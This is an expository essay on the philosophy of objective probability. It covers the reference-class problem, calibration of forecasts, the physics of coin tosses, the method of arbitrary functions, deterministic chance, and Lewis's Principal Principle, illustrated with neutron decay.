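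Hájek's own solution is that all probabilities are conditional. John Smith has no unconditional probability of living to 61. He has one probability given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50, and a different one given only that he is an Englishman. On this view, the rows of Ruth's table don't contradict each other, because their probabilities are conditional on different facts. This removes the theoretical puzzle about which number is the true one, but Ruth still has the practical problem of deciding whether to have the operation.

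The usual Bayesian advice is to condition on everything one knows, which is sensible and rules out ignoring the mother's cancer. But no other patient may match Ruth in every respect she knows about, so she has to judge which differences matter. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point in reply to a philosopher named Fuller. Calling a patient's probability a credence leaves open the difficult question of which objective facts should constrain it.

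Exchangeability describes the judgement Ruth has to make. A frequentist who applies a group's frequency to her must assume that its members are alike in all relevant respects. A Bayesian needs only to lack information that distinguishes them, but new information can change that. Dawid gives the example of Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10 per cent of his many other exams, and 40 per cent of other students fail this one. Someone who sees no relevant difference between the exams could put his risk of failing at 10 per cent, and someone who sees none between the students could put it at 40 per cent. A person who knows both figures should use neither on its own, because Karl is apparently a good student facing a hard exam. There is a way to combine the two in principle, but Dawid says it takes advanced mathematics and is far from easy.

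The ideal-observer definition avoids the problem by fixing in advance what the observer conditions on. Because her information is complete, anyone who shares her priors and learns her credence should adopt it. But Dawid observes that we should also adopt the credence of any expert who started with our credences and has since learned more. Two such experts with different evidence can have different credences, and we should adopt whichever we learn. So the fact that we should adopt someone's credence doesn't show that it is the only correct one.

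### Testing forecasts against results

Dawid also works in the other direction. He starts with forecasts for individuals, rather than a group's frequency, and asks how those forecasts must relate to what happens. The basic requirement is calibration, which means that the average forecast should match the share of events that occur. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three doctors assess the same 200 women, 100 of whom carry some gene variant.

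| Doctor | Women assessed | Forecast for each | Cases predicted | Cases that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 200 | 25% | 50 | 50 |
| B | 100 with the variant | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| B | 100 without it | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| C | 100 with the variant | 30% | 30 | 40 |
| C | 100 without it | 20% | 20 | 10 |

Each doctor predicted 50 cases in total, and 50 occurred, so all three pass the weakest test. A stricter test compares forecasts with outcomes separately for each group of women given the same forecast. C fails it because 40 per cent of the women she put at 30 per cent developed cancer. A passes because she gave every woman 25 per cent and a quarter of them developed cancer, although her forecasts do not distinguish between the women.

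Dawid's strictest test allows the examiner to check any subgroup that the forecaster could have identified from her own information. If A knew who had the variant, she fails, because her average forecast for those women was 25 per cent but 40 per cent of them fell ill. If she did not know, she passes, because the examiner cannot check her forecasts against that subgroup.

Dawid proved that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass this test in the long run, their forecasts must get closer and closer together. This nearly fixes a number for each individual without requiring a prior or an assumption that the individuals are similar. Calibration also gives us a reason to criticise the coherent bettor who has credence 0.99 in heads before every toss of an ordinary coin. He expects about 990 heads in 1,000 tosses and gets about 500, a result that his own credences imply is almost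 impossible.

However, the theorem fixes the numbers only relative to a body of information. A woman with the variant has a risk of 25 per cent on A's information and 40 per cent on B's, and more information would change the figure again. With the ideal observer's information in a deterministic world, the examiner could pick out exactly the women who will fall ill, and only forecasts of 0 and 1 would pass. Dawid adds that forecasts that pass the test may not exist, and that even if they do, they are usually impossible to compute. He concludes that individual risk remains deeply problematic, though useful for people who know its pitfalls.

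### Probabilities as the output of a method

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Benedikt Höltgen (2026) gives up the search for a true individual risk and argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone reduces a situation to a few features, then applies a rule that turns those features into a number. Jolie's doctors presumably reduced her to a woman with a certain mutation and looked up the frequency for such women. Against Hájek's view that stating the condition is enough, Höltgen argues that the choice of features doesn't settle the number. Two insurers could both classify John Smith as a consumptive Englishman of 50 and consult different mortality tables.

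A method is useful, according to Höltgen, if it is calibrated on the sets of events that matter to the person using it. He defines calibration for finite sets, so he does not need von Mises's limits. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the forecasts, and each y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not, then the forecasts are calibrated on a set when

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

He illustrates the benefit with umbrellas. A person loses 1 unit of happiness if she carries an umbrella on a dry day, 3 if she gets wet without one, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of rain is p, she expects to lose 1 − p with an umbrella and 3p without one, so she should take one whenever p is above 1/4.

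Suppose the forecast is 10 per cent on 60 days and 50 per cent on 40 days. If the forecasts are calibrated at each level, it rains on 6 of the 60 days and 20 of the 40. If she takes her umbrella only on the 50 per cent days, she loses 3 units on each of the 6 days she is caught in the rain without it and 1 unit on each of the 20 dry days she carries it, or 38 units in all. She would lose 74 by always taking it and 78 by never taking it. She could have calculated all three totals in advance without knowing on which days it would rain. The totals are the same whether or not the weather is deterministic, so a forecast of 50 per cent can be useful even if an ideal observer would have said 0 or 100 per cent.

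Nobody can be sure that a method will stay calibrated, but Höltgen shows that a good record is evidence that it will. Suppose a method's forecasts are too high by 0.2 on average over a large population. In a random sample of 500 cases, the average error would fall below 0.05 at most about 0.4 per cent of the time. A method that has done well on a large sample therefore probably doesn't have an average error as large as 0.2, provided the sample resembles the cases to come.

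Höltgen concludes that the reference-class problem is not really a problem, because people can choose whichever method promises calibration on the events they care about. This is a good answer for a hospital or an insurer. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. Jolie had one decision to make, and a forecast for a single case can be exactly calibrated only if it is 0 or 1. Höltgen admits that calibration cannot be expected when someone faces only a few grave choices, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. He thinks a method's good record still gives that person some reason to rely on it, and that it may make sense to be more cautious than when deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

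On Höltgen's account, Jolie was right to regard 87 per cent as her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on her doctors' method. Doctors who had considered her exact mutation and her relatives' ages might have given her a different number, using a method with an equally good record.

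## A coin toss whose every motion is known

Doctors have to choose a comparison group because they cannot know everything about a patient. A tossed coin is much simpler, and we can list nearly everything that affects how it lands, including how fast it leaves the thumb, how fast it spins and which side starts on top. The ideal observer knows all of this exactly, so we can work out her credence about how the coin will land.

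### Keller's coin

Keller (1986), in *The Probability of Heads*, used a simple model to explain why we consider a coin toss random even though the laws of physics and the coin's initial motion determine how it lands. In his model, the coin is very thin and starts flat, with heads on top. It turns end over end around a horizontal axis, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing, as it would in sand.

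If the coin leaves the hand at an upward speed u, gravity brings it back to its starting height after a time of 2u/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it turns ω times a second, then

number of turns = 2uω/g

After a whole number of turns, heads is on top again. The coin lands heads if the number of turns is within a quarter of a whole number, and tails otherwise.

The statistician Persi Diaconis watched typical tosses under a flashing light and found that the coins turned about 38 times a second. At that rate, a coin that starts heads up and leaves the hand at about 2.4 metres a second rises about 30 centimetres, spends 0.49 seconds in the air and makes 18.6 turns, so it lands tails. At 2.45 metres a second it would make 19.0 turns and land heads.

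| Upward speed (metres a second) | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.29 to 2.36 | 17.75 to 18.25 | Heads |
| 2.36 to 2.42 | 18.25 to 18.75 | Tails |
| 2.42 to 2.48 | 18.75 to 19.25 | Heads |

Each band is about 0.065 metres a second wide. Near these speeds, a change of 2.7 per cent in either the upward speed or the rate of spin adds or removes half a turn and so reverses the result. Most people can't toss a coin this precisely, but a machine can. Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper, and according to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), a coin it launches in exactly the same way lands the same way.

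The real world may not be deterministic, and Lewis wondered whether quantum effects might be large enough to give a tossed coin a real chance of one half. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, thinks the machine shows that they are not, because quantum effects would disturb its tosses too, and it still controls the result. This is convincing for a coin that is already in the air, when an observer who knew everything up to that point would have almost nothing left to be unsure about. But a chance event in someone's nerves could still affect how hard she flicks the coin, so an observer who knew everything up to a minute before the toss might be unsure of the result.

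### The triviality objection

The ideal observer's credence in heads is therefore 0 for a toss at 2.4 metres a second and 1 for a toss at 2.45, and it is never one half. If the whole world is deterministic, including the person tossing the coin, the observer's credence is the same a minute or a century before the toss.

The definition therefore seems trivial in a deterministic world. Saying that heads has an objective probability of 1 just means that the coin will land heads. The definition also fails to distinguish fair dice from loaded ones, since the observer's credence in a six is 0 or 1 for every roll of either. Yet the difference seems physical. Gallow points out that a casino using a loaded die could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody knew.

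Averaging the observer's credences in heads over many tosses just gives the actual frequency of heads, so trying to recover the difference this way has the problems of finite frequentism. For example, if a coin lands heads 507 times in 1,000 tosses, the credences average 0.507.

Her credence is also a poor guide for anyone else. Someone who learned it would be right to adopt it, but nobody can learn it before the toss, so advising a football captain to be certain of whichever side will come up doesn't help the captain call it.

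A defender of the definition can accept all this and say that objective probabilities exist only where the laws leave something open. One half is then just the credence of people who do not know the coin's speed, as Laplace thought. This position is consistent, but it does not explain why about half of a thousand tosses almost always land heads. People who know nothing about the coin's speed can predict that result, but their ignorance cannot cause it.

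### What happened in 350,757 tosses

A real coin wobbles because it spins a little in its own plane, like tossed pizza dough, as it turns end over end. In 2007 Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery added the wobble to Keller's model and predicted that a coin will land on the side it started on in about 51 per cent of tosses. They based the figure on measurements of real tosses, made with high-speed video and with ribbons attached to coins.

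Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* explains the geometry with two imaginary arrows. One sticks straight out of the side that starts on top. The other represents the coin's angular momentum, which summarises its spin and keeps the same direction throughout the flight. The first arrow circles around the second at a constant angle, ψ. In Keller's model ψ is 90 degrees, and the first arrow points upwards for exactly half of each circuit. At smaller angles the circle lies more towards the starting side, so that side is on top for more than half of the time. If the coin is equally likely to be at any point of the circuit when someone catches it, the probability that it lands on its starting side is

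p = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot² ψ)

for angles from 45 to 90 degrees. This gives 0.500 at 90 degrees, 0.510 at 80 and 0.608 at 60. Below 45 degrees the coin never turns over at all.

The wobble favours the starting side, whether that is heads or tails. If the starting side is random, heads still has a probability of one half.

An early test was inconclusive. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku each tossed a coin 20,000 times. Larwood started with heads on top and got 10,231 heads, while Ku started with tails on top and got only 10,014 tails. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 48 people were filmed tossing coins of 44 kinds. Of 350,757 tosses, 178,079 landed on the side they started on, a share of 0.508. This is about 2,700 more than half, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more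 than 600. The share of heads was 0.500.

The share of same-side landings varied widely between tossers, from 0.487 to 0.601 in the individual results that Bartoš and colleagues list. The lowest share, from 1,600 tosses, could easily be a chance departure from one half, but the highest, from 2,800 tosses, could not. In the model of Diaconis and his colleagues, the highest share corresponds to a constant angle of about 61 degrees, which is a very wobbly toss. The bias also shrank as people tossed more coins, perhaps because practice made their tosses less wobbly.

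Differences between the people tossing the coins affect how strong the evidence is. If we treat all the tosses as alike, the data are about 10¹⁷ times as probable under the predicted bias as under no bias. When Bartoš and colleagues allowed for these differences, the ratio fell to 2,359. That is still strong evidence, but treating tosses by different people as exchangeable had greatly exaggerated it.

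### Which number belongs to the next toss?

Suppose the person with the strongest bias is about to toss a coin that has heads on top. If this person's bias is the same for both sides, the results suggest several probabilities for heads.

| What we take into account | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| It is a coin toss | 0.500 |
| The coin starts with heads on top | 0.508 |
| This person is tossing it | 0.601 |
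| The exact speed, spin and wobble | 0 or 1 |

This is the reference-class problem again, except that for a coin we can reach the last row. The ideal-observer definition uses that row for a good reason, since the other three leave out facts that make a difference. But 0.601 is the best figure for someone who has to bet before the toss, and the best guide to this tosser's next thousand tosses.

The figures 0.500, 0.508 and 0.601 each describe a kind of toss, and nothing about the single toss makes any of them its one true probability. As descriptions of kinds of toss they are objective, because anyone can check them and nobody's opinion affects them. Vervoort treats the stability of such frequencies as a fact about nature and would probably count all three as probabilities. For coins, physics can explain much of this stability.

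### The method of arbitrary functions

The explanation goes back to Johannes von Kries in 1886 and Henri Poincaré in 1896, and Eberhard Hopf developed it in the 1930s. It has the misleading name of the method of arbitrary functions. For Keller's coin, it works as follows:

1. Use the dynamics to work out the result for every combination of speed and spin. On a graph of the two, heads and tails form alternating bands, which get narrower as the speed and spin increase.
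2. Draw a curve that shows how probable each combination is. The curve may be lopsided or have several peaks.
3. Compare neighbouring bands. If the curve changes little from one band to the next, a band of heads gets almost the same probability as the band of tails beside it.
4. Add up all the bands of heads. The total is close to one half.

Suppose the spin is always 38 turns a second and the speeds follow a bell curve centred on 2.4 metres a second. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve, and about two thirds of tosses have speeds within one standard deviation of the average.

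| Standard deviation of the speed, as a share of the average | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.47 |
| 3% | 0.499 |
| 4% | 0.500 |

A person with very precise control could get tails 95 per cent of the time, because 2.4 metres a second is inside a band of speeds that give tails. But once the speeds vary by 3 or 4 per cent, they cover several bands, and the average speed hardly affects how often the coin lands tails.

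The probability of one half for Keller's coin comes from the equal widths of neighbouring bands, not from a symmetry between the two sides, because the coin always starts with heads on top. For a wobbling coin, the bands that favour the starting side are slightly wider, and the same reasoning gives a probability of about 0.51 that the coin lands with that side up. Ordinary variation in speed changes this figure little, but variation in the wobble changes it more, which is why tossers can differ so much.

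Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, describe another case in which physics corrects a guess based on symmetry. John von Neumann is said to have calculated that a coin will land on its edge a third of the time if its thickness is about 0.354 times its diameter. He presumably assumed that every orientation in space was equally likely. But a coin that turns end over end passes through only a circle of orientations, so its thickness must be 0.577 times its diameter. Mahadevan and Yong tossed thick coins and confirmed this figure.

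The method also makes the puzzle of the cube factory less serious for coins. Suppose one person spreads her credence evenly over upward speeds between 1 and 3 metres a second, and another spreads his evenly over the heights those speeds produce. Height depends on the square of speed, so her credence that the speed is below 2 metres a second is 0.5, while his is 0.375. At 38 turns a second, however, both have a credence of 0.516 in heads, so they agree about the coin without having to find the one correct prior.

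They do need a prior that is fairly smooth. A curve that peaks in every band of heads and is zero in every band of tails would make heads certain. Gallow calls this the problem of "all too arbitrary functions". Mathematicians have often dealt with it by taking a limit. Keller proved that for any continuous curve, the probability of heads approaches one half as the curve shifts towards ever higher speeds. Poincaré had shown something similar for a roulette wheel as the number of pockets increases.

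Gallow objects that such limits tell us little about real tosses and spins, which happen at modest speeds. A roulette wheel spun at close to the speed of light would hit the air so hard that a nuclear reaction would vaporise it before it stopped on red or black.

We can avoid the limit by calculating how large the error could be for a particular device. Myrvold (2012), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, considers a wheel without friction that has n equal sectors, alternately red and black. If we know its starting position, the probability that a fixed pointer is at red after t seconds differs from one half by at most

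πV / (2nt)

Here V measures how uneven the curve for the wheel's speed is. Myrvold compares the curve to a mountain path, and V to the total distance a hiker climbs and descends along it. Suppose the wheel has 36 sectors, and its speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 12 radians a second (roughly 1.6 to 1.9 turns a second). Then V is 1, and after 10 seconds the probability of red is within 0.005 of one half. A curve with many sharp peaks has a large V, so the formula no longer guarantees a result near one half.

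### Where the first probabilities come from

The method turns the probabilities of different speeds into a probability of heads. Anyone who uses it to explain an objective probability of heads has to say what kind of probabilities the speeds have. If these are objective too, they need their own explanation, and determinism could also apply to them. The actual speed of the next toss is already fixed, so a determinist could insist on a curve with a single spike at that speed, and the probability of heads would again be 0 or 1. Poincaré called the starting curve a convention, which does little to settle what kind of probabilities it represents.

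Michael Strevens requires the dynamics of the toss to be "microconstant", meaning that the share of starting states that lead to heads is about the same in every small region. The curve describing how starting states are distributed must also be "macroperiodic", or roughly level within each such region. On Gallow's reading, Strevens takes this curve from the frequencies with which starting states actually occur, or would very probably occur in a long series of trials, which keeps observers out of the definition. However, actual tosses provide only a finite number of speeds, which we have to smooth into a curve. If we use a hypothetical long series instead, we again have to explain what "very probably" means. Strevens's account still improves on ordinary frequentism, because it derives the frequency of heads while assuming very little about the frequencies of speeds.

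Others start with credences. Leonard Savage noticed that people with very different opinions about a wheel's speed can have almost the same credence that it will stop on black. Myrvold develops this idea into a definition. He takes all the credences that reasonable people could have about the starting state, given the information available to them, and applies the true dynamics to each. If they all lead to nearly the same probability for some later result, Myrvold calls this probability an "epistemic chance" or an "almost objective" probability. It can exist even if nobody knows its value, because the dynamics may be unknown. If a die is secretly loaded, the calculation uses its real weight distribution, so its epistemic chances are unequal even if everyone believes it is fair.

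Gallow thinks this definition still depends too much on evidence. Suppose someone has a good but misleading reason to believe that a wheel will stop on black. She may then reasonably expect the speeds that lead to black, but the chance of black has not changed. Gallow therefore uses the credences that would be reasonable before having any evidence, and conditions them on the true dynamics. Sharp peaks in these credences are unreasonable because there is no evidence for treating nearly identical speeds very differently.

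This rule is much weaker than the principle of indifference, since it does not require equal credence in all speeds or all heights. A radical subjectivist would still reject it. Gallow also assumes that there is a single rational credence before any evidence, although it may be indeterminate whether that credence gives heads 0.50001 or 0.49999. Given some further assumptions about rationality, chances of this kind obey a version of the Principal Principle.

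An event can have more than one chance on this account. Gallow imagines a slot machine that starts from a "seed" number, computes a new number between 0 and 1 on each pull, and pays out if the result is in a range one thousandth wide. Almost any smooth probability distribution over the seeds gives the 300th pull a chance of about 1/1,000 of paying out. But the casino's owners chose the seed from six candidates by rolling a die, and exactly one of the six leads to a payout on that pull, so the chance relative to the die roll is 1/6.

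Both numbers follow from correct dynamics. Someone who knows the whole story should use 1/6, because she should expect about 1,000 out of 6,000 such machines to pay out, not six. Gallow accepts that both are chances and tries to explain why we should use one of them for prediction. This treatment of the slot machine is reasonable, but it means we cannot speak of *the* objective probability of an event without specifying a process.

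### De Canson's criticism

de Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, thinks that philosophers have expected too much from the method. They have said that a system's dynamics make its probabilities objective, but "objective" could mean several things. It could mean that the probabilities describe something outside the mind. The method cannot establish this, because what comes out depends on what goes in. If the curve describes how often people toss coins at each speed, the result is a frequency of heads, and if it describes someone's credences, the result is a credence.

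"Objective" could also mean that two people who disagree cannot both be right. De Canson argues that the dynamics do not establish this either. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in drawing each of the balls numbered 1, 3 and 5 from an urn, and these are the only white ones. Her credence in drawing a white ball should then be 0.3, even if she does not know which balls are white and her actual credence is different. The same rule applies to a coin toss, although nothing in the urn corresponds to the coin's flight. Her credence in heads should match her credence in the speeds that lead to heads.

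The remaining property is robustness, meaning that the probability of heads stays about the same when we change the probabilities of the speeds. De Canson accepts this but denies that robustness is a kind of objectivity. The results of a chaotic process may depend very sensitively on how it starts, but that doesn't make them less objective.

These criticisms show that the method alone cannot turn credences into chances. They are weaker against its use as an explanation of frequencies, which de Canson accepts. If people toss coins at smoothly varying speeds, about half of the tosses will land heads, whatever anyone believes. Motion is not essential, since a dart thrown at a board with very thin black and white stripes is about as likely to hit black as white for the same reason. But the stripes are a feature of the board, just as the equal widths of the bands are a feature of the coin's mechanics,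 so someone who predicts one half for either device is relying on a fact about the world.

The method also lets us assume less. We need only assume that the speeds vary smoothly over a wide enough range, which is easier to check than the assumption that heads has a probability of one half.

### Does determinism exclude chance?

Philosophers still disagree about whether the probability of one half we get in this way is a chance. Lewis thought that in a deterministic world every chance is 0 or 1. Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, agrees. He argues that chance is connected to credence, possibility, time, laws, causes and the intrinsic features of a situation, and that in a deterministic world only the values 0 and 1 are consistent with those connections.

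A coin that has left the thumb at 2.45 metres a second, turning 38 times a second, cannot land tails, given the laws and the situation. Yet if tails had a chance of one half, it should be possible. A similar problem arises from the connection between chance and credence. Suppose someone knows the laws and the coin's exact motion, and also hears that the chance of heads is one half. Her knowledge logically entails heads, so she must be certain of it, but matching her credence to the supposed chance would make it one half.

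Defenders of deterministic chance reply that the Principal Principle does not apply to this person, because her information bears on the result more directly than the chance does. Gallow makes this explicit by defining which evidence is admissible relative to a particular process. For a roulette wheel, precise information about the initial speed is inadmissible. Lewis could object that a chance at a given time should take account of everything that has happened up to then, and the coin is already moving. The time-indexed version of the ideal-observer definition has the same requirement.

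Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, argues that chances depend on the level at which we describe the world. Special sciences such as biology can have probabilistic laws even if the underlying physics is deterministic, and in Glynn's view these probabilities do everything chances should do. A coin toss described only as a toss by hand can end in heads or tails, but the same toss described by its exact speed and spin has only one possible outcome. This answers the worry about possibility, but it gives the single toss a different chance at each level, so we again have to say which one we mean.

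Ismael makes a more ambitious argument. Deterministic laws determine what follows from each exact state, but we never know the exact state of the world. Within any range of states, some may lead to heads and some to tails, and the laws don't determine how we should divide our confidence between them. Ismael concludes that every theory we can use for prediction needs probabilities for states as well as laws of motion, and that these probabilities are part of the theory's objective content.

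Testing a theory also requires assumptions about which starting conditions are likely. The laws of mechanics allow a coin to land on the side it started on in all 350,757 tosses, or in none, depending on the motion that starts each toss. The experiment could support the prediction of 51 per cent only because that prediction included an assumption about how people usually toss coins. Without such an assumption, almost no result would have counted against it.

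The argument makes a strong case that science needs probabilities even in a deterministic world, but it is less clear that these have to be chances. A Bayesian could use her own credences instead. Ismael replies that the strength of the evidence would then also become a matter of opinion. For coins, the agreement between people with different smooth priors reduces this problem. Some philosophers go further and treat a particular distribution over starting states as a law of nature, which matters more for gases than for coins.

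Part of the dispute is about words. Gallow notes that someone who thinks determinism excludes chance may accept every calculation and call the result an epistemic probability. But a real question remains about how much of the one half comes from our ignorance and how much from the coin. Gallow thinks both contribute, and the bands support this view. Their widths are physical facts that the ideal observer would also know. She could explain better than anyone why about half of all tosses land heads, but she would never use that figure as her credence in a particular toss.

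### An observer who could not exist

Nobody could know the exact state of the whole world. An observer made of matter would be part of the state she had to know, and for many systems the calculation would be too long for any physical computer. But these limits do not make the definition meaningless, because it does not require an observer with this knowledge to exist.

An observer who knows the coin's every motion is impossible, but that does not make the probability of heads one half again. Predicting Keller's coin takes only a multiplication and a division, and the measurements need not be perfect unless the coin is close to the edge of a band. A person operating Diaconis's machine can be almost certain of the result without superhuman abilities.

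We could instead define objective probability by what a real, well-equipped observer could know. Myrvold's epistemic chances are similar, because they depend on the information available to reasonable people. But the probability would then depend on the equipment. Suppose a camera measures the coin's speed just after launch as 2.4 metres a second, and its spin as exactly 38 turns a second. If the error in the speed has a standard deviation of 4 per cent, the probability of heads is 0.500. If a better camera reduces the error to 1 per cent, the probability is 0.23, and at half a per cent it is 0.05. This definition therefore gives a single probability only if we specify the camera.

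## A neutron's decay and chances the past does not settle

A better camera improves a prediction about a tossed coin because the coin's motion already determines how it will land. On the usual reading of quantum theory, no measurement could similarly improve a prediction of when a free neutron will decay. A neutron outside an atomic nucleus eventually decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, with about a 50 per cent chance of doing so in the next 608 seconds. Two neutrons can be identical in every physical respect at noon and still decay at different times, so the ideal-observer definition can give a decay a probability between 0 and 1.

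### Why the chance needs a date

The chance that a new neutron decays within t seconds is

1 − 2^(−t/608)

This gives a 50 per cent chance of decay within 608 seconds and a 75 per cent chance within 1,216. But a neutron that has survived for 608 seconds has the same chance of decaying in the next 608 as one that has just formed, so its chance of decaying before the 1,216-second mark is only 50 per cent. The definition of conditional probability gives the same answer, since (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

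| Seconds the neutron has survived | Chance that it decays before the 1,216-second mark |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 |
| 304 | 0.646 |
| 608 | 0.500 |
| 912 | 0.293 |
| 1,200 | 0.018 |
| 1,216 | 0 |

If the neutron decays after 700 seconds instead, the chance jumps to 1 and stays there.

The basic version of the definition gives one fixed number. If we take the neutron's formation as the starting time, that number is 0.75, even for a neutron that has already outlived the 1,216 seconds. The time-indexed version gives the right number in every row.

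David Lewis makes the same point with a labyrinth in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Someone enters at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 per cent at first, fall to 26 per cent by 11:30 after some bad turns, and rise to 78 per cent by 11:45. If she reaches the centre at 11:49, it is 100 per cent from then on. Lewis showed that the later chance of an event is its earlier chance given everything that happened in between, which is also how a person's credences change when she conditionalises. The time-indexed version explains this easily, since the chances it defines are the credences of someone who conditionalises on history as it unfolds.

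### The Principal Principle

Lewis argues that if a reasonable person is certain that a coin's chance of landing heads is 1/2, her credence in heads should also be 1/2. It should stay there even if she learns that the coin's weight is off-centre and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, as long as she remains certain about the chance. She might be unreasonable to remain certain, but evidence of this kind should change her credence about the next toss only by changing what she believes about the chance.

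Someone who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. If her credence is 0.27 that the chance of heads is 0.5, 0.22 that it is 0.35, and 0.51 that it is 0.8, her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8, or 0.62.

Lewis generalised these answers into the Principal Principle. If a person knows that the chance of A at time t is x, and the rest of her evidence is "admissible", her credence in A should be x. He then derived a second form:

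Cr(A | H and T) = Ch(A)

Here Ch(A) is the chance of A at time t, and Cr is any reasonable set of credences a person could have before getting any evidence. H is the complete history of the world up to t. T is the complete theory of how chances depend on history, which includes the fact that a free neutron always has a one-half chance of decaying in the next 608 seconds. The derivation uses the fact that H and T are both admissible and together imply the chance of A. Someone who knows H and T learns nothing new from hearing that the chance is x, so we can leave that clause out.

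Apart from its symbols, this equation is almost the same as the time-indexed version of the ideal-observer definition. Lewis presented the equation as a link between two things, credence and chance, while the definition uses it to define chance in terms of credence. Masterton (2013), in *Understanding Admissibility*, thinks Lewis was drawn to the second reading, on which chance is the degree of belief a reasonable person would hold if they had the most complete evidence possible.

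### Admissible evidence

The condition about admissible evidence excludes people who have information about the outcome beyond its chance. In *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, Christopher Meacham imagines a crystal ball that reliably depicts the future. Someone who sees in it that a coin will land heads should be nearly certain of heads, even if she knows that the chance is 1/2. In Lewis's own example, a person who hears from a fairly reliable witness in the afternoon that the noon toss landed heads should not keep her credence at 1/2.

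Evidence is admissible, in Lewis's sense, if it affects our credence in an outcome only by affecting our credence about that outcome's chance. History up to t normally qualifies, although a past that contained genuine prophets would be an exception. Statements about future chances often do not qualify. Suppose someone learns, when a neutron forms, that 608 seconds later its chance of decaying before the 1,216-second mark will be one half. She can infer that the neutron will survive the first 608 seconds, so her credence that it decays before the mark should be 0.50, although the chance when it forms is 0.75.

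Lewis never defined admissibility exactly, and the ideal observer needs a definition too, because hers says that she knows "nothing about what happens after t". The philosopher Ned Hall proposed one. Evidence E is admissible for A, he suggested, if the person is certain that the chances treat the two as independent, so that

Ch(A | E) = Ch(A)

Masterton accepts that the Principal Principle holds whenever this condition does, but doubts that the condition captures what Lewis meant. The condition also gives odd results if we use the gap between the two chances to measure how inadmissible evidence is. Suppose an infallible prophet says that a coin will land heads and that a die will show a five. The gap is 1/2 for the coin and 5/6 for the die, even though both prophecies reveal the result completely.

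### Chance as an expert

Hall's definition fits a wider picture in which chance is an expert to whom a reasonable person defers. People defer to experts for two reasons. Some experts have more information, like a colleague who has already seen the exam results, and others are better at judging what a piece of information supports. Hall thought that chance resembles the second kind. A person with evidence E should ask how probable A is according to the chances, given E:

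Cr(A | E and Ch(A | E) = x) = x

This version does not need to exclude inadmissible evidence. Suppose a detector checks a neutron after 608 seconds and reports correctly, nine times out of ten, whether it has decayed. Someone who reads "decayed" should raise her probability of decay from the original 0.5 to 0.9. She can still defer to the chances that existed when the neutron formed, because the chance of decay given that report was already 0.9.

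Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2017) argues in *The Double Life of Probability* that we should defer to chances, as we would to an expert, only if they obey the rules of probability. On this argument, if they broke those rules, some other set of numbers would be closer to the truth whatever happened, and nobody should defer to numbers that are certain to be less accurate than a known alternative.

We should defer to the ideal observer because she is an expert in both of Hall's ways, but it is less clear what she knows about neutrons that makes one half the right answer.

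### The circularity objection

The observer's credence is 1/2 because the laws she knows give the neutron that chance, as with Rayo's seaborgium particle. Her credence reflects the chance as a thermometer reading reflects the temperature, and we can't define the chance by her credence any more than we can define temperature by what a perfect thermometer would show.

We could try to avoid the circle by removing the chances from what she knows. She would still know when each past decay happened and could estimate the half-life from that, but any pattern of decays is compatible with any half-life. Ten neutrons might all decay within 304 seconds, although the chance of this is only about 1 in 215,000. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in *Three Roads to Objective Probability*, imagines a world in which every atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, happens to decay early. Physicists there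 would reason correctly and still arrive at a half-life that is too short. In Maudlin's view, even a perfectly rational being who watched all of history, from beginning to end, would not know for certain that the half-life of tritium is about 4,499 days.

An observer who is not told the chances would therefore be wrong about them in some possible worlds, and telling the observer the chances makes the definition circular.

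Lewis saw the problem. He remarked that the second form of his principle looks like an analysis of chance, but he doubted that it was one, for two reasons. First, the principle implies that any two reasonable people who know H and T agree exactly about A, however different their priors, but ordinary standards of reasonableness do not guarantee this. We can require people to obey the rules of probability, to rule out nothing that is possible, and to expect the future to resemble the past. But if one set of credences meets these standards, a slightly altered set will too, and the two will give A different probabilities given H and T. The obvious way to rule out the second set is to say that reasonable people follow the chances, which brings chance back into the definition.

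Second, he doubted whether anyone could specify T without mentioning chance. When asked whether either problem had a solution, he provisionally answered, "most likely not, but it would be worth trying". He later looked for T in the overall pattern of events, which forced him to revise the principle.

### Rationalism and localism

In a lecture note for MIT OpenCourseWare, Rayo calls the bolder view rationalism: objective probability is nothing more than its link with a perfectly rational agent's credence. Rationalists hold that to say the objective probability is 1/2 is just to say that reason, applied to the complete history of the world, requires a credence of 1/2. They deny that the agent's credence reflects a separate fact.

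This answer would remove the circle, but it would require us to derive a half-life of 608 seconds from the history of the world by reason. The principle of indifference does not help. A neutron will either decay within 608 seconds or not, and it will either decay within 1,216 seconds or not. If we gave each of these alternatives a credence of 1/2, our credence in a decay between the two times would be zero.

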